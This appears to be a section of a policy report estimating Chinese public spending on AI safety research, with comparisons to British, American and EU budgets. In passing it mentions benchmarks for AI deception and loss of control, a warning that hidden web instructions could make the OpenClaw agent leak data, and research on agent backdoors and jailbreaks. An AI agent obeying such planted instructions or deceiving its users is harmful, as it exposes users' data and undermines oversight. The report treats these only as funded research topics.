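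The vouchers use public money to make computing cheaper and, in Yizhuang and Hangzhou, to steer companies towards Chinese technology. As the two sources describe them, none of the schemes requires recipients to do safety research. The 550 million yuan from Shenzhen, Yizhuang and Hangzhou alone is more than eight times the central estimate for the Shanghai laboratory, so a safety total that included it would mostly reflect cities' efforts to attract AI companies.

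A small part of the 550 million yuan could arguably be counted. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register with the internet regulator, and Sun reports that their applications include a safety self-assessment of more than 100 pages. The tests cover 31 listed risks, and companies presumably run some of them on subsidised computers. But companies do this work mainly to comply with content and security rules, and nobody publishes how much computing it takes. If it used 1 percent of the subsidy, that would be 5.5 million yuan, more than all the broad-scope money in the NSFC calls for 2025.

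A computing voucher would count as safety spending only if the recipient used it for an identifiable safety project. Shanghai's scheme is open to "entities" that rent computing, so the laboratory might qualify. If it rented the 20 million yuan of computing in the central estimate, a voucher could cover up to 6 million yuan. The total cost would stay the same, but that 6 million would appear in the voucher budget instead of the laboratory's own.

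## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the state testing bodies

The China AI Safety and Development Association first appeared in public on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that work to reduce the risks of AI. The first two, in the UK and the US, date from late 2023 and test advanced models.

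The China AI Safety and Development Association doesn't seem to have accounts, and it leaves testing to its members and other state bodies, some of which also sell their services. A national institute with its own accounts would make Chinese spending much easier to estimate.

### A network that runs on its members

The association's eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The last two are institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

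The fullest study of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, and found no sign as of June 2025 that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. The association's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that many of the association's leading staff have posts at the university, which presumably pays them.

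The association's legal form is unclear. Its Chinese name means "network", although the English word "association" suggests a registered membership body. A Tsinghua institute still called it a "collaborative network" in July 2026, in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). If the association isn't a legal entity, a ministry that wanted to fund it would probably have to pay Tsinghua or another member, and the money would not be identifiable in that member's accounts.

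It is also uncertain which ministry that would be. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the association's launch, wrote that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They suggest the backer may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, though the science ministry, MIIT and the internet regulator also shape AI policy. The support may not have been financial. The document the association presented in Paris encourages countries to invest more in safety research, but the published excerpt contains no Chinese pledge.

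The association's events are consistent with it relying on other institutions' resources. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the Paris event, according to the Tsinghua institute's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The July 2026 evening dialogue in Shanghai, attended by more than 70 people, had four co-hosts, three of them Tsinghua institutes.

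CCID could be providing some of the administration. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find it among the members because it has little to do with AI. But it coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and might do the same here. They also suggest that CCID could be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

Even a proper secretariat of five people would cost only 4 million yuan a year, at the 800,000 yuan each assumed above for a researcher in Shanghai. Very little of that would be research money, since the association's main job is to represent China abroad. As far as anyone can tell, the members hold the research money.

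### The testers and the standards committee

CAICT has the longest testing record of any member. It has evaluated AI systems for outside organisations since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. It also manages an industry alliance and an MIIT laboratory for AI evaluation.

In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its safety benchmark. It adds tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, which fall within the narrow scope, as well as tests of AI agents and of AI in sectors such as energy and finance. But AI Safety in China reports that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of this list, and the first results dealt with agents that run on personal devices. An estimate of CAICT's spending based on the benchmark's contents could therefore include tests that CAICT hasn't yet run.

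The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, works on the security side of *anquan*. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the centre warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. It now gives separate advice to ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. This work falls within the broad scope, though most of it is advice rather than research.

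Both bodies also help write standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, announced a working group on AI safety, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs it. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT, the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

WG9 began with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by a European standards office in China. At its first meeting it discussed eight proposals for new standards and five standards already under way. At its second meeting, in May, it discussed 16 proposals.

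### What the budgets show

It is unclear whether CAICT and CNCERT publish their own budgets, or whether any line in their parent bodies' budgets mentions AI safety. The best guide to what a CAICT budget might look like is the 2026 budget of another MIIT institute, the China Academy of Industrial Internet, which studies connected factories and their security. The nine tables in that budget, *中国工业互联网研究院2026年度部门预算*, sort spending by broad function, not by research topic.

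The institute expects an income of 805 million yuan in 2026, including about 35 million (4.4 percent) from that year's general public budget and about 545 million (67.7 percent) from services. It doesn't report how much of the service income comes from ministries commissioning studies and how much from companies buying tests, so public money could make up most of its total income or very little of it.

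CAICT may have a different mix of funding. But if its finances are even roughly similar, an estimate based only on its budget appropriation would miss most of its spending, and one that treated all its spending as public might include a lot of company money.

The central government pays directly for at least one large item. CAICT has invited builders to apply for work on a new "innovation base" in Beijing with 286,100 square metres of floor space. The tender notice, *中国信息通信研究院信息通信技术产业创新基地建设项目施工招标资格预审公告*, estimates the contract at 2.45 billion yuan, all from the central government. The project's name and description cover information technology in general.

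If AI safety staff end up using 1 percent of the building, their share of the contract would be 24.5 million yuan. This is 9.6 million yuan a year over the planned 929 days of construction, nearly twice the broad-scope money in the NSFC calls for 2025. Over a 50-year life for the building, it is about 0.5 million a year. The 50-year figure is better for estimating what research costs, but a government budget would show something closer to the construction-period figure.

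Some state testing centres have no regular state funding. Guizhou province's centre for network and information security testing carries out work for the provincial industry department, but its 2026 budget, *贵州省网络与信息安全测评认证中心2026年单位预算公开信息*, classes it as a unit that covers its own costs. If the centre began testing AI models, the work would ordinarily count as state testing but might involve no public funding.

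None of these documents gives the cost of an AI safety project, so the documented minimum for state spending includes nothing from the association or the testing bodies.

### Staff on another body's payroll

TC260's accounts probably include only a fraction of WG9's cost. The China Electronics Standardization Institute provides the committee's secretariat, and the experts who write the standards have jobs elsewhere. The vice-chair from CNCERT presumably stays on CNCERT's payroll while he does committee work.

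TC260's January 2026 draft guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, shows how widely the cost can spread. It lists 51 main drafters and 22 organisations. Fourteen are state institutes, data centres and laboratories, including CNCERT and units of the education and emergency ministries. Two are state-owned banks, whose contribution isn't public funding, and six are technology companies, including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. The guide lists the drafters separately from the organisations, so it's unclear how many of the 51 were on the public payroll.

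Staff time at WG9's two-day meeting in May 2026 also cost about 2.2 million yuan, before travel. More than 350 people attended, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). That is 700 working days, or 2.8 years of work at 250 working days a year, and the estimate assumes 800,000 yuan per person-year. The participants came from more than 200 organisations, which had no reason to record their share of this cost as AI safety spending.

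The estimates for the parent bodies may already include some of these costs. For example, the figure for Shanghai AI Laboratory covers all the time its researchers spend on safety, which would include any time spent on drafts for WG9. Adding a separate sum for the working group would count that time twice.

### Tests that companies pay for

CAICT's 2021 catalogue, *产品服务导册*, offers testing, certification and consulting for sale to governments, public institutions and companies. Its AI pages list "comprehensive AI testing" near smart-city consulting and smart-home product certification (CAICT, 2021).

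*Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that many companies take part in CAICT's evaluations for commercial reasons, because a good score helps to persuade customers. The public results have usually been anonymous, so a company that takes a test can learn something about its own product that the public can't, which is a fair reason to charge it for the test.

CAICT's fees for safety tests, if it charges any, are not known. Six companies completed its first round of tests for robots and other AI with a physical body, SESEC reports. If such a round cost 10 million yuan, for example, and the companies paid 6 million in fees, an estimate based on staff and computing would correctly put the cost at 10 million, but public funding would be only 4 million. If CAICT made a profit on the round, public funding would be zero, and the surplus might pay for other research.

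Excluding all of CAICT's service income to leave out company fees could understate state spending. When a ministry commissions a test, CAICT may record the payment as service income, just as it would a company's fee.

### One project, several owners

Anyone estimating spending could also easily count the same work twice. At the Shanghai dialogue of July 2026, for example, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, introduced his team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model", a scheme for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. The association organised the event, so a list of its activities would naturally include both projects, even though Tsinghua and the laboratory had done the work.

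The maturity model could also be part of TC260's work. One of TC260's priorities for 2026 is assessing "AI security capability maturity", and the laboratory's director chairs the working group responsible for AI. The names suggest that the two efforts are connected, though they may not be the same project. If they are the same and the work costs 5 million yuan, adding up spending by the laboratory, the association and the working group would count it three times, as 15 million.

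People can also have several affiliations. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation, which is a founding member of the association, and he also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. A survey of institutes could list his research under all three. Groups outside the association create further overlaps. Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* describes a committee of 58 organisations that includes CNCERT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

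Accountants deal with this by consolidating, which means adding up what each body spends and subtracting the payments the bodies make to one another:

Total = (sum of each body's spending) − (sum of payments between the bodies)

If MIIT gives CAICT 10 million yuan for its evaluation laboratory and CAICT spends it all on tests, the same 10 million appears in both institutions' accounts. Subtracting the transfer gives the correct total of 10 million. Lent staff and shared projects often involve no payment to subtract, so the safest rule for them is to count the work only at the institution that pays the people who do it. Under that rule, the association's counted spending would be at or near zero.

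### Whether testing and standards are research

The case for counting testing as research is strongest when the tests are new. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model deceives its users or might escape control, so a team that builds such a test has to find out what works. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* puts safety evaluations under technical research and treats standards as a separate function. Testing bodies also take part in ordinary security research. Researchers from CAICT, which is a testing body, worked with researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University to find and repair a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

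Some standards work also involves research. WG9's remit includes doing research and investigating the state of AI security standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). In spring 2026 it discussed a mandatory standard for AI agents that covers emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. Control researchers study similar problems, and someone has to work out which requirements are technically possible. SESEC reports complaints that the technology is immature and that even the definition of an agent is unclear, which suggests that the drafters can't just write down established practice.

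However, much of the work produces rules or certificates but little new knowledge. A proposed TC260 guideline on personal information would let people opt out of having their data used for training in four clicks or fewer, and setting that limit is a policy decision. When CAICT runs an existing test on another product, the customer gets a score, but the test method doesn't improve. Companies also do a great deal of testing just to satisfy regulators, and counting it as research would make a country's reported research spending rise whenever its rules became stricter.

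It is better to count developing new tests and running experiments with general findings about models as research, and to exclude routine product tests and the negotiation of standards. This distinction is hard to apply from outside because the same employee may design a test and later run it for a customer. China Mobile, a state-owned operator, leads the drafting of the agent standard, so even if the drafting counts as research, much of the cost isn't public funding.

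An invented example shows how much depends on the two choices. Take a testing team of 20 people who cost 16 million yuan a year, and assume that a quarter of their work goes into new methods. Suppose also that the team's income has the same mix as that of the China Academy of Industrial Internet, with 4.4 percent from the public budget and 67.7 percent from services, and leave out the rest because its source is unclear. Public funding for the team's research, in million yuan, would then be:

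| What counts as research | If companies buy all the services | If government bodies buy all the services |
|---|---|---|
| All testing and standards work | 0.7 | 11.5 |
| New methods only | 0.2 | 2.9 |

The estimate varies by a factor of four depending on what counts as research, and by a factor of 16 depending on who pays CAICT for its tests. A list of those customers would therefore probably improve the estimate more than an agreed definition of research would.

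## Concordia AI's reports: judging the money by the research it produces

Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise behind the newsletter AI Safety in China, has surveyed Chinese safety work regularly since October 2023 and also tests models itself. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*).

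Its surveys count research papers, the starting point for an estimate of spending based on output.

### Concordia AI on state funding, 2023 to 2026

The first survey concluded that the state had yet to make a major investment in safety research, through either NSFC grants or government plans and pilots, according to Sixth Tone. That conclusion doesn't specify what counts as "major", and it gives little information about core funding, which is probably the larger item.

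The verdict also depends on which AI systems the research covers. The AI megaproject's 2020 safety task covered neural networks in general, whereas Concordia AI concentrates on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models and specialised models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering.

By then, some local governments were calling for alignment research, though not necessarily funding it. The first survey found such calls in some local measures promoting large models, in places such as Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI later counted six provincial jurisdictions with policies on large models or human-level AI. These policies aim mainly to speed up development, as Ng explains in *AI Policy in China*, but include provisions on safety testing.

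The May 2024 edition added the NSFC's small call on generative AI. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the 2025 edition ends with "Safety as a Service", a section about companies that sell safety testing.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the 2026 edition of the organisation's report on 14 July. Its brief of 15 October 2026 lists "AI safety funding" in the subtitle, along with draft AI laws and a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It is unclear whether the July report or the October brief gives a figure for state spending, or whether Concordia AI still holds its 2023 view.

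### How Concordia AI counts papers

According to EconoTimes, the July 2026 report counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

| Period | Papers per month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 on average | 13 |
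| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The last two rows appear to cover single months, which can be misleading because researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines. Still, a rise from 6 to 57 is far too large for deadlines to explain.

The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* explains the selection rules, which may have changed since. Concordia AI collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only those on frontier models, which excluded many safety papers about smaller models. It also left out work on military AI, data security and the protection of model weights.

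The result is close to this report's narrow scope, but not identical. Concordia AI counts watermarking and deepfake detection, which belong to the broad scope. It omits interpretability work on small models, which an NSFC grant could easily be funding.

Concordia AI identified key groups by the last two or three names on each paper, since those researchers probably guided the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among those names on at least three frontier safety papers. The 2023 list used a looser rule, which is why the number of groups fell from 13 to 11 while the number of papers more than doubled. The number of groups is therefore a poor measure of growth and an even poorer measure of spending.

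A "Chinese" paper can also involve no Chinese public money. The 11 groups of 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's Responsible AI team. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of Chinese cities because researchers in the United States did the relevant work.

### From papers to yuan

The simplest output-based estimate multiplies three numbers:

Public spending per year = N × c × g

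N is the number of papers a year, c is the average full cost of a paper, including salaries and computing, and g is the share of that cost paid from government budgets.

Twelve months at the June 2025 rate would give N = 432 papers, and twelve months at the April 2026 rate would give N = 684. The midpoint is 558.

The values for c are assumptions. A cheap paper might take two graduate students four months each. At 100,000 yuan per student-year, plus about 33,000 yuan for supervision and computing, it would cost 100,000 yuan. Some papers of this kind only ask existing models a few hundred questions. An expensive paper might take five full-time researchers six months. At the 800,000 yuan per researcher per year assumed earlier for Shanghai, plus 1 million yuan for computing, it would cost 3 million yuan. The central value is 500,000 yuan.

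The mix of groups gives a rough idea of g. If all 28 groups published equally, and the state paid for everything at the 20 universities and nothing at the other eight, g would be 71 percent. State laboratories among the other eight would raise g, and company contracts at the universities would lower it. The range below runs from 40 to 90 percent, with a central value of 70.

At the central values, public spending is about 195 million yuan a year ($27 million). The last two columns change one input at a time.

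| Input | Low | Central | High | Total with low value (million yuan) | Total with high value (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 432 | 558 | 684 | 151 | 239 |
| Cost per paper (million yuan) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 39 | 1,172 |
| Public share | 40% | 70% | 90% | 112 | 251 |

The total ranges from 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) with every input low to 1.85 billion yuan ($260 million) with every input high, a factor of 107. Treating the three errors as independent, as with the 2018 estimates, narrows the range to roughly 30 million to 1 billion yuan, a factor of about 34.

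Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how much a paper costs. Measuring that cost would narrow the gap between the lowest and highest estimates from 107-fold to less than fourfold.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory estimate offers a weak check. At one paper in ten, the laboratory produces about 56 a year. The narrow-scope half of its estimated safety costs came to 32 million yuan, or about 580,000 yuan per paper, which is close to the central value. But the laboratory's headcount was an assumption, it shares the cost of its papers with co-authors, and some of its safety work never becomes a paper.

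Authors usually name their grants in a paper's acknowledgements, so checking these could improve the estimate of the public share. The estimate would still be uncertain, because one grant can appear in dozens of papers and authors may not mention students' stipends or the university's computers.

The method does show fairly well that most of the money behind these papers comes from outside the NSFC's special calls. The narrow-scope money visible in those calls for 2025, 2.3 million yuan, would pay only about 4,100 yuan ($580) towards each of 558 papers. Even the lowest output-based estimate is more than seven times that sum. Much of the rest probably comes from the same core budgets and general grants that other estimates try to count, so adding the output-based figure to those estimates would count that money twice.

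### Why papers can rise without new safety money

Between June 2025 and April 2026 the monthly count rose by 58 percent, while the narrow-scope funding visible in the NSFC's calls fell slightly from 2025 to 2026. Several things could explain this difference.

A university can produce more safety research without a larger budget, most obviously by having students change topics. Suppose a professor has ten doctoral students and moves five of them from making models faster to making them safer. If each writes two papers a year, the university gains ten safety papers a year on the same budget. The state is then paying for more safety research, but no official decided to fund it, so whether it has "spent more on safety" depends on what one means by the phrase.

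Career prospects affect what researchers choose to study as much as grants do. Fu Jie, the Hong Kong interpretability researcher, told Sixth Tone in early 2024 that his safety work didn't necessarily bring career rewards, and that people needed to know it wouldn't hurt their careers. If Chinese universities and international conferences have since come to value safety research more, the number of papers would rise even without more funding.

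Talent grants allow the same shift, for example towards jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

Some of the growth may also come from Concordia AI's rule for selecting papers. A group that studied attacks on small image classifiers in 2022 would not have entered the dataset. If it applied the same methods to a large language model in 2026, its papers would count, even if its staff and funding had not changed. Nobody has measured how much of the growth this explains, but it could be a lot, because robustness was already a strong field in China and much of machine learning has moved to large models.

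Some of the money also comes from companies. Peking University worked with the AI team of WeChat, the messaging app, on hidden backdoors in AI agents. A Tsinghua group worked with RealAI, a company that sells safety testing, on using images to attack Google's and OpenAI's models. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) refers to a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by the model developer Z.AI. If 1 percent of a billion dollars paid for published research in one year, that would be 71 million yuan of private money, more than a third of the central estimate above.

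Z.AI may be unusual. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority. Several people they spoke to argued that American limits on chip exports leave the developers with less computing power for safety tests. If most Chinese companies treat safety as a compliance obligation, they pay for a lot of routine testing but relatively little of the research in Concordia AI's dataset, and the public share is nearer the high end of the range.

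The market for safety services is also easy to overstate. BotSmart, which sells compliance testing, puts the Chinese "AI safety market" at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024. ChinaTalk doubts the company's figures. It reports that China's internet regulator has received more than 6,000 filings for AI products, and that online vendors quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan to prepare one for a generative AI service. If every filing had cost the top price, the total over all years would be about 480 million yuan, or half a percent of BotSmart's figure for 2024 alone. That figure must include much more than filings, perhaps ordinary cybersecurity.

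According to ChinaTalk, many local governments also reward companies for registering a model, sometimes with millions of yuan. Like the computing vouchers, this money isn't tied to safety research.

### Corvino and the independent researchers

In a ChinaTalk essay of 5 October 2026, Nick Corvino argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, few donors support the field and it has few established full-time jobs. Companies that sell safety services depend on finding customers, and the rules for nonprofits favour work inside established institutions. Corvino studies China and AI as a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment and previously worked for ChinaTalk, according to the Carnegie Endowment's page *Nick Corvino*.

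The rules are especially strict for foreign donors. A foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, and the money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. If that partner is a university, a foreign gift could help pay for a paper that looks state-funded.

Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, out of 151 billion for all causes, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the data company Yishan Data. They don't report donations to AI safety separately. If 0.1 percent of the research donations went to AI safety, that would be 14.6 million yuan, more than six times the narrow-scope money in the NSFC calls for 2025, so even a few gifts could matter. Corvino's account suggests that little of this money reaches independent groups.

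His argument is persuasive about the people it describes, but it is weak evidence about public spending. The Chinese state pays for research mainly through universities, institutes and companies, so a researcher outside them would probably receive nothing whether the state spent 20 million yuan on safety or 1 billion. Of Concordia AI's 28 groups, 20 are at universities, which is consistent with either amount. The essay is mainly useful for showing where to look for unrecorded state money, which is much more likely to be in a university's wage bill than in grants to independent groups. In the West, where foundations pay for much of the deeper safety work, the same complaint would be evidence of a different gap.

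### Calls for a minimum share

Several prominent Chinese experts have called for safety to get a fixed minimum share of AI resources. Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just founded an AI company, proposed in November 2023 that at least one fifth of researchers work on safety. According to Sixth Tone, Andrew Yao and the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan signed an international appeal the same month for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, called for 10 percent of capital. By May 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* listed minimum funding levels among the topics Chinese experts were discussing.

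These proposals are harder to compare than their percentages suggest. Suppose a developer spends 40 percent of its budget on staff and 60 percent on computing. If a fifth of its researchers worked on safety but used only 5 percent of the computing, safety would get 11 percent of the money. That would satisfy Lee, and Zhang too if "capital" means the whole budget, but is only a third of what Yao and Xue asked for.

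The experts do not appear to have said what the share was at the time. Their calls are evidence that well-placed people thought it was too low, though some of them worked at Tsinghua, whose laboratories would have gained from an increase. They also made these calls before most of the growth in papers.

The output-based estimate shows roughly how far China is from these targets. If the CSET shares still held, public AI research spending in 2025 was about 20 to 86 billion yuan. Colvin and colleagues' shares imply a much lower total, which leaves out military research and comes to about 4.9 billion yuan when scaled up. The central estimate of 195 million yuan for safety would then be 0.2 to 4 percent of public AI research spending, below both Zhang's 10 percent and the appeal's one third.

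Safety's share would reach a third only under unlikely assumptions. If every input to the safety estimate took its high value and the AI total took its lowest, the share would be 38 percent. The average paper would then have to cost 3 million yuan, which is hard to believe in a field where students do much of the work.

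## Comparing China with the UK, the US and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and funds research on their risks, had a budget of £66 million ($89 million) for the financial year 2025/26. It appears as a single line in the research plans of DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department that runs the institute. No similar budget line is known for any of the Chinese bodies that do similar work, so any comparison is between a British budget and a Chinese estimate.

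No published comparison of public spending on AI safety appears to include a Chinese figure. Recorded Future's comparison with the United States covers all AI research, not safety specifically. Singer and colleagues compare the structure and tasks of China's AI safety association with those of foreign safety institutes. They write that the UK and the US set up new government bodies, while China, like Canada, France and India, brought existing organisations together. Comparing the institutes' budgets would therefore put Chinese spending near zero, because the association's members pay for the work.

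### Public figures for the UK, the US and the EU

DSIT plans to give AISI £60 million in each of the four years from 2026/27, or £240 million in total. This is 9 percent less per year than in 2025/26, before adjusting for inflation, although DSIT says in a footnote that it is enough to maintain current operations. DSIT also warns that its figures are a guide and that actual spending may differ.

In October 2026 HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced an additional £120 million for AISI but didn't say over how many years (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. If it were all paid in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million.

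The same announcement lists three other items under "AI Security": £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure. Most of that money is for using AI to detect diseases or defend computer networks, not for making AI itself safe. AISI gets 29 percent of the £415 million under that heading.

AISI also runs grant programmes, including a £5 million Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. AISI's *Grants* page describes the aim as work on both "AI security and safety", so British grants can mix the two, as Chinese grants for *anquan* can.

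The larger programme is the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. In February 2026 the British government put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes the £27 million as money that would be made available, while the fund's website describes it as money already awarded in the first round. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000, or 4.3 million yuan, nearly nine times the size of the NSFC's grants for generative AI.

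AISI probably pays its share of both programmes from its own budget, so adding them to the £66 million would count some money twice.

The British figures are incomplete too. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) both support the Alignment Project, according to the government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*. DSIT's plans for 2025/26 show only a single total for each agency, £8.8 billion for UKRI and £184 million for ARIA. Any other safety research they fund is as hard to identify in those plans as safety research in the NSFC's general competitions.

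The closest American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sources disagree slightly about its budget for fiscal year 2026. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of Congress, says CAISI had received $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI research. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the official explanation of the law, which sets a ceiling of "up to" $10 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts CAISI's current level at $11.0 million.

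The president has asked Congress to raise that to $28.0 million for 2027. CAISI would use the money partly to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. It would also study Chinese models and promote American AI abroad, so not all of it would go to safety research. The fiscal year began in October 2026, but the bill that would fund NIST, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. A separate bill would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, but an authorisation doesn't itself provide any money. The House science committee advanced that bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

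The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also funds safety research. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace" among its agency-wide investments. Safety grants could fall under either, and their total is unclear. Any defence spending on safety research would be additional, and its total is also unknown.

The EU funds AI safety mainly through the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It is unclear how much either spends on AI safety. Estimating the share of Horizon's budget that goes to safety would take the same steps as for the NSFC calls, and the estimate would still leave out national spending by France, Germany and the other member states.

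EU and UK figures can also overlap. The UK budgeted £2.7 billion for EU programmes in 2025/26, including Horizon Europe and the Copernicus satellites. If a British university wins a Horizon grant for safety research, the EU total would include a grant partly funded by the UK. Adding part of the UK's contribution to the British total as well would count that money twice.

| Funding | Amount | Stage | Period | Per year ($ million) |
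|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | Budgeted | One year | 89 |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | Budgeted | Four years | 81 |
| AISI, addition of October 2026 | £120 million | Announced | Not stated | |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million, partly private | Awarded | Not stated | |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Announced | Not stated | |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $10–11 million | Budgeted | One year | 10–11 |
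| CAISI, fiscal year 2027 | $28 million | Announced (requested) | One year | 28 |
| All NIST AI research, fiscal year 2026 | At least $55 million | Budgeted | One year | 55 |
| NSF safety grants | | | | |
| EU AI Office, safety work | | | | |
| Horizon Europe, safety calls | | | | |

The dollar figures for the UK assume $1.34 to the pound, the rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used to convert the extra £120 million. None of the rows shows confirmed government spending.

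### A Chinese total for 2025

The Chinese figures below are for 2025, in millions of yuan, and combine the grant calls, the AI megaproject and the Shanghai laboratory. They cover only government money, so they leave out guidance funds.

| | Narrow scope | Broad scope | Who pays | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented floor | 2.3 | 5.1 | Central government | Published budgets of NSFC calls, split evenly |
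| Plausible additions | 27 | 59 (range 9–267) | Mostly Shanghai | Assumed staff and computing at Shanghai AI Laboratory; even split of the 2020 megaproject call |
| Unknown | | | Central and local governments | No usable amounts |

The floor is provisional because it uses the budgets of calls for proposals, not the amounts awarded. Of the 59 million yuan in additions, 54 million is the government's share of the Shanghai laboratory's safety costs, assumed to be 83 percent. The other 5.1 million is one year of funding for the megaproject's 2020 safety task. It equals the NSFC figure by coincidence. The task adds nothing for 2025 if it lasted three years instead of five. The narrow-scope column includes half of the laboratory's costs and none of the megaproject task.

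The last row could well be the largest. It includes university salaries, ordinary NSFC grants that fund safety research, and the publicly funded part of CAICT's testing. It also includes BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory, provincial grants, any matching funds from government budgets, and secret research.

By this report's calculation, the first two rows add up to 64 million yuan ($8.9 million) under the broad scope and 29 million ($4.1 million) under the narrow one. About 84 percent of the broad total comes from one laboratory whose headcount is assumed, and that total could be anywhere from 14 million to 272 million yuan ($2 million to $38 million).

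The estimate based on research papers, 195 million yuan ($27 million), is another estimate of the total, so it can't be added to this one. It is three times as high, perhaps because it covers universities or because the average paper costs less than the assumed 500,000 yuan.

AISI's budget is public, so we can use it to check the method used to estimate the Shanghai laboratory's spending. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to the department's annual report, DSIT (2026). Under the central assumptions for Shanghai, 100 full-time researchers would cost 80 million yuan and their computing 20 million, a total of 100 million yuan ($14 million). AISI's actual budget is more than six times that.

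Part of the difference must come from higher British salaries. AISI also has non-technical staff, gives out grants and may use much more computing. The method clearly leaves out some of the costs of running a safety institute, so the Shanghai estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, provided the assumed headcount is about right. But multiplying it by six would be wrong, because some of AISI's costs are specific to it.

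### Comparing unlike amounts

Comparing AISI's full budget with the lower bound on Chinese spending produces the largest distortion. AISI's $89 million is 124 times the $715,000 visible in the NSFC calls, but 10 times the $8.9 million total and only about three times the estimate based on papers.

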